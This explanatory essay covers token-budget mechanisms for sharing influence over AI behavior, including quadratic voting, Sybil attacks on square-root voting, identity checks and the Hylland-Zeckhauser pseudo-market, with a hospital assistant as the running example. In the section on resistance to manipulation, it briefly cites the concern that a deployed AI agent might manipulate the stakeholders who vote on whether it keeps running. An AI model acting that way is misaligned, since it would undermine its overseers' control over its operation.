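# Artificial currency mechanisms for sharing influence over AI behavior among stakeholders

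## What token budgets are and what they would decide

An artificial currency mechanism lets a group of people divide things up or make decisions together without using money. An organizer gives each participant a budget of *tokens*, which have no value outside the mechanism, and participants spend them on the outcomes they care about most. Economists have worked on such schemes since at least the 1970s, mostly for settings where payment would be illegal or seem wrong, such as assigning places in schools and university courses. The idea that these mechanisms could also decide how an AI system behaves is newer and mostly untested.

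In economics, a *mechanism* is any fixed procedure that turns what participants report into an outcome. A *stakeholder* is a person or group with a recognized claim to influence how an AI system behaves. A stakeholder's *share* is the fraction of all tokens it receives from the organizer. If the organizer issues 400 tokens and gives 100 to a hospital's nurses, the nurses' share is a quarter.

### Why a developer might want a rule

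In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) point out that a few decision-makers still make many of the consequential choices in AI development. They count everyone the system affects as a stakeholder, which can mean the public at large.

Developers who train a model on human feedback combine people's views by some rule, even if they never chose one. They pay annotators to compare pairs of the model's answers, and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. They then adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the reward model. Where annotators disagree, the fitting procedure determines how their preferences are combined. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews findings that the result comes close to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point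 for each rival a voter ranks below it.

Majority voting is the obvious candidate for a rule. With two options, it gives nobody a reason to vote against their own side, but it ignores how much people care. If 60 patients would slightly prefer short answers and 40 need long ones to manage an illness, short answers win. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (Braverman, 2021) explains that majority rule rescales the gap between a voter's two options to 1, whatever its true size, which shrinks strong preferences and inflates weak ones. Asking voters to write down their intensity doesn't fix this, because a voter gives up nothing by writing 20 instead of 10. Over a series of votes, the same 60 people can also win every time.

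One reason to leave the choice to experts is that most people can't judge the consequences of a training decision. Bachmann and colleagues accept that regulators or advocacy groups with technical knowledge may have to represent the wider public. But an expert who knows exactly what a rule will do may have little idea how much a patient minds it. Bachmann and colleagues also warn that, on choices such as a model's architecture, developers can easily cite technical requirements to justify disregarding public opinion altogether.

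Developers could also sell influence, and many blockchain projects already do something similar. They run as decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), in which holders of a *governance token* vote in proportion to how many they own, and anyone with money can buy more. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the overlap between the two fields, calls this "inherently plutocratic" because concentrated wealth becomes concentrated power. According to the survey, people have explored community governance of AI alignment but not put it into practice, partly because AI companies are centralized and partly because stakeholders' varied values are hard to combine.

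A price carries useful information about how badly the buyer wants something. Token budgets are meant to keep that information while removing the effect of the buyer's wealth.

### Honest reports, and why many decisions help

A mechanism is *strategyproof* if no participant can gain by misreporting preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in 1975, applies to voting rules that use no randomness, let voters rank the options in any order, and allow three or more options to win. Such a rule is strategyproof only if one voter always decides the outcome.

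Braverman notes that scoring the options instead of ranking them does not avoid the problem. Using chance does not help much either. Drawing one voter at random and adopting that voter's favorite is strategyproof, but if half the voters love A and hate B, the other half love B and hate A, and everyone likes C almost as much as their favorite, the draw will never pick C.

Limiting the vote to two options removes the incentive to vote dishonestly, but it ignores how strongly people care. A budget is another way to address dishonesty. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, showed that the losses from dishonest reporting become negligible when the same people face many similar decisions and must budget their claims across them.

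In Jackson and Sonnenschein's simplest case, two people face one yes/no decision. Each person is for or against, and cares either mildly (1) or strongly (2), with all four combinations equally likely. They vote, and toss a coin if they disagree. They disagree half the time, and in half of those cases one of them cares more. The coin goes against that person half the time, so one decision in eight goes to whoever cares less. Asking them how much they care would not help, because both would always claim a 2. If there are two decisions and each person can claim a 2 on only one, the organizer is in effect asking, "Which decision do you care more about?", and a false answer gains nothing.

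With more decisions, each person's announcements have to match the known frequencies, with a quarter strongly for, a quarter mildly for, and so on. As the number of decisions grows, the share of decisions on which people have to lie to fit the budget goes to zero, and so does the gain from any further lying. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, later had to loosen a bound in the original paper, but the theorem still holds.

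The result assumes that the organizer knows in advance how common each intensity of preference is, and that a person's preference on one decision is independent of their preference on the next. Both assumptions look doubtful for rules about an AI system, where someone who wants caution on one rule will often want it on the others too.

Hortala-Vallve (2007), in *Inefficiencies on Linking Decisions*, dropped the assumption of known frequencies and studied a finite number of yes/no decisions. He found that any strategyproof mechanism for linked decisions is equivalent to one in which each voter divides a single point among the decisions, so nothing is lost by using that budget format. He also found that no mechanism can be strategyproof, respond to intensity, and always adopt what every voter wants. In the journal version, he specifies that this impossibility holds when voters may have any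 preferences at all.

In one of his own examples of this trade-off, the mechanism scales each voter's preferences so that their squares add up to 1, averages the scaled scores on each proposal, and adopts the proposal with a probability of one half plus half that average. The mechanism is strategyproof and responds to the intensity of voters' preferences. But if there are four proposals and every voter wants all of them equally, each scaled score is 1/2 and each proposal passes with a probability of only 75%, which few organizations would accept.

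A practical scheme with a handful of decisions will therefore probably not be fully strategyproof. A voter who expects a popular rule to pass anyway will save her tokens for a close vote, much as voters in ordinary elections abandon candidates who have no chance. How much damage this does is partly an empirical question.

### Where stakeholders could act on an AI system

Bachmann and colleagues find openings for collective input throughout development, from deciding whether to build a system, through data collection and labeling, to the system's behavior after release. Four of these openings matter most for token budgets. They differ in whether stakeholders would use tokens to buy a *scarce item*, which only one or a few of them can have, or to settle a *shared decision*, which binds everyone.

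| Point of influence | What stakeholders would settle | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Written guidelines | Which principles the model should follow | Shared decision |
| Preference data and reward weights | Whose comparisons train the model, and how much each group's count | Shared decision |
| Choices while the model runs | Which sources it draws on, what it puts in an answer | Mostly shared; places in a short list are scarce |
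| Access to computing time | Who may run the system, and for how long | Scarce item |

Most people would probably want their say in the written guidelines, which some developers call a constitution. Researchers who train models on a constitution typically take its contents as given, and Bachmann and colleagues suspect that in practice a company board often decides them.

Choices made while the model runs are harder to classify. Bachmann and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises secondary school students on what to study. Education authorities want it to cover both public and private institutions, which is a shared decision. But eight institutions also each want a prominent place in its answers, and those places are scarce if an answer names only three degrees. Bachmann and colleagues think running a complex collective procedure while the model runs is typically infeasible, so stakeholders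 would have to agree on principles beforehand.

Computing time is the clearest scarce item, since a supplier can meter it and withhold it. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a governance scheme based on rationing it. Verified stakeholders spend a special currency for or against letting a deployed AI agent run during the next period. If support is broad enough, the agent gets a license for a certain amount of computing time, which grows with the margin of support up to a safety ceiling that support cannot raise. Even this scheme mixes the two kinds, since computing time is scarce but whether the agent runs at all is a shared decision.

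This sorting determines which evidence is relevant. Much of the field evidence on token budgets comes from course seats, which are scarce, so a student who bids too little goes without one. But a nurse who spends nothing on a guideline she favors still gets it if others spend enough tokens on it. Success in course allocation is therefore fairly weak evidence about written guidelines, and experience with voting is more relevant.

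The main mechanisms divide along the same line:

- In a *pseudo-market*, participants buy scarce items with tokens at prices that balance supply and demand.
- In *repeated token auctions*, participants bid for scarce items round after round from a limited budget; without money, Guo and Horner argue, tying future allocations to present ones is the only way to draw out truthful information.
- Under *quadratic voting*, which suits shared decisions, casting v votes on a question costs v² tokens, so 2 votes cost 4 tokens and 3 votes cost 9.

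### A hospital's AI assistant

Suppose a hospital is introducing an AI assistant for its patients and staff, and has to settle four yes/no rules:

1. The assistant gives patients their test results before a doctor has seen them.
2. It writes notes in plain language.
3. It names its sources.
4. It suggests outside providers.

Patients, nurses, doctors and administrators form four groups, each with 100 tokens. The groups decide all four rules together because the assistant will follow one policy for everybody. If each patient could choose plain or technical notes, nobody would need to vote on that rule. Under quadratic voting, a group could use its tokens to cast 10 votes on a single rule or 5 on each of the four.

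Simple voting would work badly for this hospital. Patients outnumber everyone else, so with one vote per person they would decide all four rules whenever they agreed. With one vote per group, the groups could easily tie two against two. Neither method measures how much people care about each rule. A patient waiting for a biopsy result may care a great deal about early access and hardly at all about sources.

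The hospital case also suits collective control fairly well, since a hospital at least knows who its patients and staff are and can reverse a rule about plain language a month later. Chandra and colleagues judge that their scheme fits AI systems with an identifiable community of stakeholders, reversible effects and outcomes that somebody can check. They rate an agent that allocates a city's resources as a strong fit and a general consumer chatbot as a poor one, because the chatbot has no bounded community and could contribute to catastrophic harm. They base these ratings on judgment rather than trials.

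### Three tests

Any scheme for sharing influence over an AI system should meet three tests: proportionate influence, resistance to manipulation, and independence from wealth.

Bachmann and colleagues give a usable standard for proportionate influence: a group that makes up x% of the stakeholders, appropriately weighted, should be able to influence at least x% of the decisions. Under this standard, a group that holds a quarter of the hospital's tokens but loses on every rule, year after year, has a complaint even if each vote was fair. The weighting is contestable, and Bachmann and colleagues doubt that strictly equal weights are always right, because an AI system may affect some people far more than others.

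Resistance to manipulation requires more than strategyproofness, which concerns one participant acting alone, because people can also pose as several participants or coordinate their spending. Chandra and colleagues add that the AI agent might manipulate the people who decide whether it runs, a danger that ordinary votes don't have. They regard this as the central open problem for their scheme.

Independence from wealth means that money should not buy a larger say, and an example from the same paper shows how hard this is to guarantee. Five supporters of an agent contribute 4 units of currency each, and one objector contributes 36. Under simple addition, the objector would win 36 to 20. Chandra and colleagues instead add the square roots of each side's contributions and square the total, which gives the supporters (5 × 2)² = 100 against the objector's 36, so the agent runs. They write that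 this filters wealth out, which seems too strong. A lone contributor's total always equals what that person put in, so the objector could still stop the agent by contributing more than 100. Whether a rich objector can do this depends on who hands out the currency and whether anyone can buy more of it.

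## Who gets tokens, and how they are kept apart from wealth

An organizer has to decide who receives tokens, and that decision alone can settle the outcome. Suppose the hospital has 900 patients, 100 nurses, 64 doctors and 36 administrators. If every person gets one token, the patients hold 82% of all tokens. If each group gets 100 tokens to split equally among its members, the patients hold 25%, and one administrator holds as many tokens as 25 patients.

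Under quadratic voting, casting n votes on a rule takes n² tokens, so the number of accounts matters too. If 900 patients each hold one token in a separate account, they can cast 900 votes on a rule. If they pool their tokens in one account, they can cast only 30. The table gives the most votes each group could cast on a single rule.

| How the organizer issues tokens | Patients | Nurses | Doctors | Administrators | Patients against all staff |
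|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per person, separate accounts | 900 | 100 | 64 | 36 | 900 to 200 |
| One per person, pooled by group | 30 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 30 to 24 |
| 100 per group, pooled | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 to 30 |

With separate accounts, the patients can win all four rules. If each patient spreads a token evenly over the rules, each casts half a vote per rule, for a total of 450 votes on each. The staff can put all 200 of their votes on one rule and still lose it. Giving everyone the same number of tokens is easy to defend as a principle, but it does not guarantee a minority any influence.

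Giving each group the same number of tokens protects small groups, such as doctors who are accountable for what the assistant tells patients. But someone has to draw the boundaries between groups, and people will fight over them. If the nurses persuade the hospital to count day nurses and night nurses as two groups, they hold 200 of 500 tokens, or 40% instead of 25%.

The organizer could also give more tokens to people whom the system affects more. Suppose 100 of the patients have a chronic illness and use the assistant every week. To let each of them cast two votes on a rule instead of one, the hospital has to give them four tokens each, which raises their share of all tokens from 9% to 29%.

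A token budget already lets people concentrate their influence on the rules they care about most. A patient who cares only about early test results can spend everything on that rule, so extra tokens make sense only for people whom the assistant affects more across the whole set of rules. Asking people how affected they are would invite exaggeration, so the hospital would need something it can observe, such as the number of appointments. Use of the assistant would be a poor measure, because anyone could chat with it daily to earn tokens. There is little evidence on how people react to different shares, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a project, Inclusive.AI, that compared an equal split with an 80/20 split on questions about AI.

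### Equal budgets for agents that act for people

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined shipwreck survivors who divide an island's resources by auction, each bidding with the same number of clamshells. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes something similar for AI agents that act on behalf of users. Every user would start with the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agent would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power, proprietary datasets or a high-priority slot for a task. Bids should reflect how much the user wants each resource, and large bids might need extra approval.

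On this view, the auction is fair if it passes Dworkin's envy test, which requires that no user would prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own. The test suits scarce items but is of little use for shared decisions, because everyone ends up with the same guidelines and has no other bundle to envy.

Giving everyone equal currency is meant to stop people with better agents from getting more than everyone else. Tomašev and colleagues concede that it may fail to do so, because a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of the same resources. The auction also leaves out people who have no agent or do not want one to act for them. They propose the scheme but report no trial of it.

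### Rules that separate tokens from money

The currency in *Virtual Agent Economies* can change hands. In one example, two agents want the same holiday accommodation, and one gives way in return for currency that it can spend on something its user wants more. Tomašev and colleagues also consider letting people exchange the currency for ordinary money, with regulation and some human oversight. That may be acceptable for holiday bookings. A scheme for sharing influence over an AI system probably needs stricter rules:

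- Nobody can buy tokens from the organizer. Otherwise a company that wants the assistant to recommend its clinics could simply outspend the patients.
- Nobody can give or sell tokens to anyone else. Without this rule the ban on purchases is useless, since the company could buy from patients who need cash more than they need a say.
- Nobody can redeem tokens for cash. If the hospital paid $5 for each unspent token, voting would cost money, and poorer patients would have more reason to abstain even though everyone started equal.
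- Nobody can spend tokens on anything else, such as parking. Otherwise patients who have to drive would have less left for the vote, and the spending would no longer show only what people think about the assistant.

The ban on transfers also blocks swaps that would leave both sides better off, like the one over the holiday accommodation. Software can only partly enforce the ban. Designers can make blockchain tokens non-transferable, for instance as reputation badges (Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues, 2026, *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI*), but no software can stop a token holder from handing over a password or taking money to vote a certain way.

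### When capital carries votes

Governance tokens usually break most of these rules on purpose. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines 48 organizations with large treasuries on the Ethereum blockchain. It compares the tokens to company shares, since a holder typically gets both a vote and a financial asset. Earlier work it cites found that in most such organizations, three accounts held more than half of the voting power that people actually used.

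Pahari and colleagues argue that some well-meant safeguards concentrate power further. Of 36 organizations that require holders to register before voting, 32 had less than half of their eligible tokens registered. In 15 organizations, registering means locking tokens for a set period, which is harder for someone who may need the money. The rules for issuing tokens also matter, because 19 of the 48 organizations can create new tokens without limit, and doing so would shrink the share of everyone who doesn't receive them. An organizer of an artificial currency has the same power unless it fixes the total, or a formula for it, in advance.

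Many token holders don't vote. *New Online Communities* (DuPont, 2024) reports that Liu and colleagues found a turnout of 1.77% across 50 organizations, with the top three voters holding 63% of voting power. Turnout in a single vote may understate how engaged people are. Ballandies and colleagues point out that about 45% of Swiss voters take part in any one referendum, but 80–90% take part in at least one over four years. Even if more small holders voted, the largest ones would keep their voting weight.

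In Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for AI work, money gives people some influence over the AI itself. Participants called miners run AI models, and validators score their outputs. The network combines the scores by taking a median weighted by *stake*, the amount of Bittensor's currency behind each validator. A validator with more money behind it therefore has more influence over what counts as a good answer.

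In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) analyzed nearly two years of records from Bittensor's 64 subnets, each a separate market for one kind of AI work. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets (blockchain accounts) held 90% of the stake. Miners' rewards correlated with their stake at roughly 0.5 to 0.8, but with the scores that are supposed to measure quality at only 0.1 to 0.3. Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another blockchain AI company. Their data stop in February 2025, just before Bittensor changed how it values subnets, so current figures could be different.

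Bittensor makes decisions about its own rules differently. It used to have a twelve-seat Senate, in which a member needed more than 2% of all stake and a newcomer with more stake could displace the member with the least. According to Bittensor's *Governance* page, the developers have since removed the Senate, and there is no on-chain voting today. This took away one advantage of the rich without giving ordinary users a vote. Three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation control upgrades. A planned review body would have up to 32 seats and reserve 16 of them for the validators with the largest stakes.

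### One person with many accounts

A popular way to weaken large holders is to count the square root of the tokens in each account, so a holder with 100 times as many tokens gets only 10 times as many votes. This is the same arithmetic as in quadratic voting. But because the square root applies to each account separately, one person can get more votes by splitting their tokens among several accounts. Gaining influence by posing as several participants is called a *Sybil attack*.

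If someone splits w tokens evenly over n accounts, each account holds w/n tokens and casts √(w/n) votes. Together the accounts cast

n × √(w/n) = √(nw) votes,

which is √n times what a single account would cast. So 100 tokens give 10 votes in one account, 20 votes in four accounts of 25 tokens, and 100 votes in a hundred accounts of one token. Under one-token-one-vote, splitting gains nothing.

Supporters of square-root voting have replied that fees make splitting too expensive in practice. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, built a model to check this. In the model, an attacker with a budget of *a* tokens wants as many votes as possible. Preparing the attack costs *p* tokens. Each account then costs *s* tokens to fund and *v* tokens to vote from, and may need a minimum balance of *m*. The model covers any voting rule in which an account's votes depend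 only on its balance and some balance earns a vote.

The proof starts with a balance m that earns a positive number of votes, f(m). With a budget of a, the attacker can fill about a/m accounts with that balance and cast about (a/m) × f(m) votes. Doubling the budget doubles the number of accounts and therefore the votes. Fees raise the price of each account from m to m + s + v, so the attacker can afford fewer accounts, but doubling the budget still roughly doubles the votes. Voting power therefore grows at least in proportion to capital, which the square root was supposed to prevent.

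Bennett and colleagues also work out the best attack on the square-root rule, which is to leave in each account as many tokens as the account cost in fees. If fees are one token per account and preparation is free, an attacker with 100 tokens opens 50 accounts, loses 50 tokens to fees and casts 50 votes, compared with 10 from a single account. With 10,000 tokens, the attacker casts 5,000 votes instead of 100. Quadrupling the fee only halves the attacker's votes. A fee that rose steeply with each additional account could work, but the organizer would have to know which accounts belong to the same person.

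To estimate the cost of an attack, they replayed the ten most recent completed votes, as of April 2026, in each of five blockchain organizations. They calculated how many votes the real participants would have had under a square-root rule, and how much an attacker would need to spend on tokens and fees to match them. The table shows average costs per vote.

| Organization | Cost under one-token-one-vote | Cost under the square-root rule, with splitting | Ratio |
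|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 | 1,472 |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 | 1,820 |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 | 1,172 |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 | 3,006 |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 | 4,039 |

In the simulation, an attacker captures a $300 million Uniswap vote by splitting about $75,000 across many accounts. The same money in a single account would give only 1/259 of the votes needed. Bennett and colleagues also tried a fourth-root rule, which reduces the voting power of large accounts further. The cost of capturing the Uniswap vote fell to about $1,300, because an attacker gains more from splitting money when large accounts lose more voting power.

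Nobody carried out this attack, and the ratios probably understate what it would eventually cost, because the replay assumes that other holders leave their tokens where they are. If large honest holders split theirs across wallets too, the attacker would have to match them almost token for token, and the cost would climb back toward $300 million. The square root would then achieve nothing, since votes would again follow wealth. Lui and Sun suggest capping the stake that counts for each wallet in Bittensor, but this has the same problem, because a large holder could spread its stake over more wallets.

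Non-transferable tokens prevent this kind of splitting because nobody can move a budget into new accounts. But if an organizer gives every account a fresh budget, false accounts become more valuable. Someone who registers four times gets four budgets of 100 tokens and can cast 40 votes instead of 10 without buying any tokens. An artificial currency therefore depends even more on identity checks than a governance token does.

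### Checking identity, and what it costs

The hospital can check patients and staff against its own records. Because it already has their names, the main new privacy risk is that it could see how they vote, so it would need a way to keep ballots secret. The developer of a public chatbot has no such records to check people against.

*Proof of personhood* systems try to give each human a single credential. BrightID uses people's connections to others to infer that they are real and distinct, while World, formerly Worldcoin, scans their irises. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that users might have to show such a credential before they receive their starting currency.

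Bennett and colleagues warn that these systems can intrude on privacy, that they exclude people who cannot or will not enroll, and that attackers can farm or buy credentials. How much the systems intrude on privacy depends partly on the technology. Tomašev and colleagues describe World's system as keeping a code derived from the iris without storing the scan, but Bennett and colleagues still consider biometric scanning a privacy drawback. People also can't replace an iris as they would a password.

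Exclusion changes who holds the tokens. If 200 of the 900 patients refuse to enroll, the patients lose 22% of their tokens under equal issue per person, but none under equal issue per group, where the remaining 700 speak for all 900. The people who refuse may well be those who trust the developer least and whose views the scheme most needs. The choice of provider could add to their distrust. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also co-founded World.

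Bennett and colleagues argue that identity checks stop an attacker from buying credentials only if the credentials cost more than winning is worth to the attacker. If a credential sells for $50, adding 900 false patients would cost $45,000. That is far too much to spend on a rule about plain language, but it might be worth it to a company that hopes the assistant will send patients to its clinics.

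DuPont tried to find false accounts without asking anyone for identification. He trained a neural network on voting records from Snapshot, a platform that many blockchain organizations use, and merged accounts that behaved very similarly. This shrank the voting network by 2–5%. But similar votes don't prove a common owner. Fifty nurses who follow their union's advice would look much like one nurse with fifty accounts. The 2–5% figure is also a poor guide to how common false accounts would be under quadratic voting, because these organizations usually give one vote per token, so splitting tokens among several accounts brings no extra votes.

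Another option is to add a second chamber, so that a proposal must pass once under the square-root rule and once under one-token-one-vote. An attacker who spent $75,000 to win the first Uniswap vote would still have to spend $300 million to win the second. No one has to prove who they are, but the largest holders get a veto, so the wealthy keep much of their power. The hospital could avoid that by giving each of its four groups one vote in the second chamber and requiring three in favor. False patients could then swing only the patients' vote in that chamber.

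Bennett and colleagues also suggest an identity quorum, under which a proposal needs yes votes from a minimum number of verified people as well as enough votes overall. The other voters could stay anonymous, which preserves more privacy than checking everyone. But an attacker would need to buy only enough credentials to fill the quorum. For a hospital, ordinary identity checks look better than any of these, because it already knows who most of its stakeholders are. For a public chatbot, every option has a serious drawback, and it isn't obvious which is the least bad.

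### What money still buys

Even if every identity check worked and every budget were equal, richer stakeholders would keep some advantages. For example, a company can pay someone to work out what a proposed rule would do. That work takes time, and a single voter rarely changes the result, so most people have little reason to do it themselves.

*Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (Beccuti and Schneider, 2026) models delegates who vote on other people's behalf. In the model, a delegate who puts in more effort gets better information and attracts more votes from others. If effort costs money, a group with paid staff could gain both advantages.

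The organizer could pay delegates from a common fund, so that poorer groups can afford good ones too. But Beccuti and Schneider show that if one answer looks more likely from the start, no payment rule can make honest voting strictly the best choice at every level of effort. Paying only the members of a large enough winning side works better than simply sharing out the money, but dishonest voting can still be stable under that rule. They assume that delegates care only about pay and effort, so the result may be too pessimistic for patients who care about the assistant itself.

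Better advisers are also an advantage. Tomašev and colleagues cite early experiments in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. In a token vote, a good adviser could predict which rules will have close votes, while a patient without one would have to guess.

The advantage wealth gives in campaigning may be the hardest to remove. Suppose the company with the clinics, which holds no tokens, sends leaflets to all 900 patients and persuades 300 of them to put their tokens on the rule that lets the assistant suggest outside providers. Ballandies and colleagues report that nobody has studied campaign finance in blockchain organizations, and mention Seattle's trial of campaign vouchers as a possible model. The hospital could likewise give each group an equal budget for leaflets, but it would also need a way to limit what outsiders spend.

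## Buying scarce items with equal budgets

Even if every stakeholder holds the same number of tokens, someone still has to set prices. For scarce items, most later work builds on the pseudo-market in Hylland and Zeckhauser's *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions* (1979). The paper was partly a response to a problem at Harvard College, which had to assign first-year students to its upperclass houses. In 1977 Harvard began filling everyone's first choices before considering any second choices. A student who listed a popular house first and lost the draw might find her second choice full too, so it was often safer to list the second choice first, and administrators believed that many students did.

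### How the pseudo-market works

Nobody can live in half a place in a house, but people can hold a 50% chance of getting one. Hylland and Zeckhauser therefore let participants buy chances:

1. The organizer gives every participant the same budget, say 100 tokens.
2. Each participant writes down a number for each item, to show how much they value it compared with the others. Only the proportions count, so writing larger numbers across the board changes nothing.
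3. A computer sets a price for each item. If an item costs 200 tokens, a 40% chance of getting it costs 80. At least one item is free.
4. For each participant, the computer buys the affordable chances with the highest expected value. A participant's chances must add up to 100%, and if two combinations are equally good, the computer buys the cheaper one.
5. If participants have bought more of an item than exists, the computer raises its price. If they have bought less, it lowers the price. It then repeats step 4 until demand matches supply.
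6. The organizer draws lots in a way that fills every place and gives everyone exactly the chances they bought.

Suppose three hospital departments want engineers to adapt the AI assistant to their work. The engineers have time for one long project and one short one, so one department will get nothing. The values below come from an example in Hylland and Zeckhauser.

| Department | Value of long project | Value of short project | Value of nothing | What it buys | Expected value | Expected value if departments choose in random order |
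|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 100 | 10 | 0 | 50% chance of long project | 50 | 36.7 |
| Surgery | 100 | 10 | 0 | 50% chance of long project | 50 | 36.7 |
| Pediatrics | 100 | 80 | 0 | Certain short project | 80 | 60 |

Suppose the computer first tries a price of 150 tokens for the long project and 100 for the short one. Cardiology and surgery each spend all their tokens on a two-thirds chance of the long project. Pediatrics could do the same for an expected value of 67, but it buys the short project instead, because getting that for certain is worth 80 to it. The chances bought by cardiology and surgery add up to 1⅓ long projects, but only one exists, so the computer raises its price to 200. Each can then buy a 50% chance, which makes demand match supply, and the hospital tosses a coin to decide which of them gets the project.

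All three departments do better than they would by choosing in random order. They all rank the outcomes the same way, so a procedure that used only rankings could not have found this improvement.

The final draw gets harder with more participants, because separate draws could give two departments the same project. Hylland and Zeckhauser solve this by shifting chances around loops in the table of purchases. Each shift keeps everyone's overall odds the same and reduces at least one uncertain chance to zero, so the process ends with a definite assignment.

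Adjusting prices can also backfire, because raising the price of an oversubscribed item can increase demand for it. *Computational Complexity of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme for One-Sided Matching Markets* (Vazirani and Yannakakis, 2020) describes a buyer who values one item at 10 and another at 2. With 100 tokens and prices of 200 and 10, her best plan is a 47% chance of the first item and a 53% chance of the second. If the cheaper item's price doubles to 20, she can afford less of the expensive one and has to fill the gap with the cheaper one, so she buys a 56% chance of it. Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that balancing prices always exist, though, and they found them by trial and error in every example they tried.

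### Envy and honesty

Each department has 100 tokens and faces the same prices, so each could have bought whatever another bought. Cardiology could have bought the certain short project, but it values that project at 10 and its own purchase at 50. Nobody envies anyone else's purchases, and the same reasoning works for any number of participants and items. Economists call this outcome a *competitive equilibrium from equal incomes* (CEEI), in which everyone gets the best bundle they can afford from the same budget and demand matches supply.

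Equal budgets prevent envy only before the lottery is drawn. If surgery loses the coin toss, it will prefer cardiology's project to getting nothing. Equal budgets also don't make people equally well off. Hylland and Zeckhauser see nothing unfair in guaranteeing an unpopular position to the one person who likes it, even if nobody else has more than a 60% chance of their first choice.

The outcome is also efficient, meaning that no other assignment of chances would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Anyone who would gain from a different assignment must have been unable to afford their new chances, so those chances cost more than the ones they bought. Since the total supply is fixed, somebody else's new chances must cost less than their old ones. That person must be worse off, because otherwise the computer would have bought them the cheaper chances.

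A participant who is too small to move prices has no reason to lie. The computer buys the best affordable chances according to the numbers she reports, so false numbers can only get her something she likes less. But in a small market, one participant can move prices. Hylland and Zeckhauser give a case with three participants who all value the first item at 100 and the last at 0, but value the middle one at 90, 60 and 10. If everyone is honest, the second participant's expected value is 53.3. If she reports 77 for the middle item, its price rises from about 113 tokens to 131, and the price of the first item falls from about 188 to 169. The first participant can then afford only a smaller chance of getting the middle item. The second participant gets the chance that the first gives up, and her expected value rises to 55.0.

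When they extended the example to 81 participants, with 27 places of each kind, any misreport left the corresponding participant worse off. A hospital with a handful of departments looks more like the original, smaller example.

A mechanism is *strategyproof in the large* if the gain from misreporting vanishes as the number of participants grows. Peysakhovich and Kroer (2019), in *Fair Division Without Disparate Impact*, showed that for items people can split, such as computing time, the most anyone can gain shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of participants. They assume that the supply of each item grows along with the population, the number of different items stays fixed, and participants' values are random.

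Divisible items are easier in other ways too. The organizer doesn't need a lottery, because people can receive hours directly. If each extra hour is worth as much to a person as the last, the organizer can find an equilibrium by choosing the allocation that maximizes the product of everyone's total values. Standard optimization software can solve this quickly.

### Bundles of whole items

Many people want several items, and one item may be worth little without another. Hylland and Zeckhauser could extend their method to some of these cases, but not to arbitrary preferences. A lottery could also leave one person with everything and another with nothing, so an organizer may prefer to sell the items rather than chances of getting them.

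Equal budgets can make it impossible to find prices at which demand matches supply. Suppose cardiology and surgery want time with outside testers, who offer one long slot, one medium slot and one short slot. Both departments value these at 12, 6 and 5, so both prefer the long slot alone to the other two together. If each has 100 tokens, they can afford the same bundles at any prices and will choose the same one, so there are no prices at which only one department wants the long slot.

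Giving cardiology one extra token solves the problem. At prices of 101, 60 and 40, cardiology buys the long slot, and surgery spends its 100 tokens on the other two.

*The Combinatorial Assignment Problem* (Budish, 2011) builds a general mechanism from slightly unequal budgets, called approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes (A-CEEI). The organizer draws budgets at random from a narrow range and looks for prices at which demand roughly matches supply. Everyone then gets the best bundle they can afford. Budish proved that such prices exist, however narrow the range, if the organizer tolerates a limited mismatch.

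The *clearing error* measures this mismatch. It is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps between demand and supply, ignoring empty places that cost nothing. If one course has three students too many and another has four empty seats at a positive price, the error is √(9 + 16) = 5. With M courses and at most k courses per student, some set of prices keeps the error at or below

√(σM) / 2, where σ is the smaller of 2k and M.

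With 50 courses and five courses per student, the bound is about 11. It does not depend on the number of students, so it matters less as classes get larger.

Unequal budgets can cause envy, but only to a limited extent. Suppose a student with 100 tokens envies a classmate who spent 101 on five courses. The most expensive course cost at least a fifth of that, so the other four cost at most 81. The student could have afforded those four but chose something else, so she doesn't prefer them to her own schedule. Her envy would end if the classmate's most expensive course were removed.

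The organizer has to draw the budgets without looking at anyone's preferences, or people could lie to get a bigger budget. With random budgets, nobody envies a person with fewer tokens, and this makes A-CEEI strategyproof in the large.

But "large" here means far more students than there are possible rankings of schedules, as Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*. Ten courses allow 1,024 schedules, and the number of ways to rank them has more than 2,600 digits. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing at the size of a real school, so Budish and colleagues used data from real students to look for ways they could gain by misreporting their preferences.

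### How hard it is to find the prices

Finding an A-CEEI is *PPAD-complete*. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Finding an A-CEEI remains hard even if budgets are allowed to differ somewhat more.

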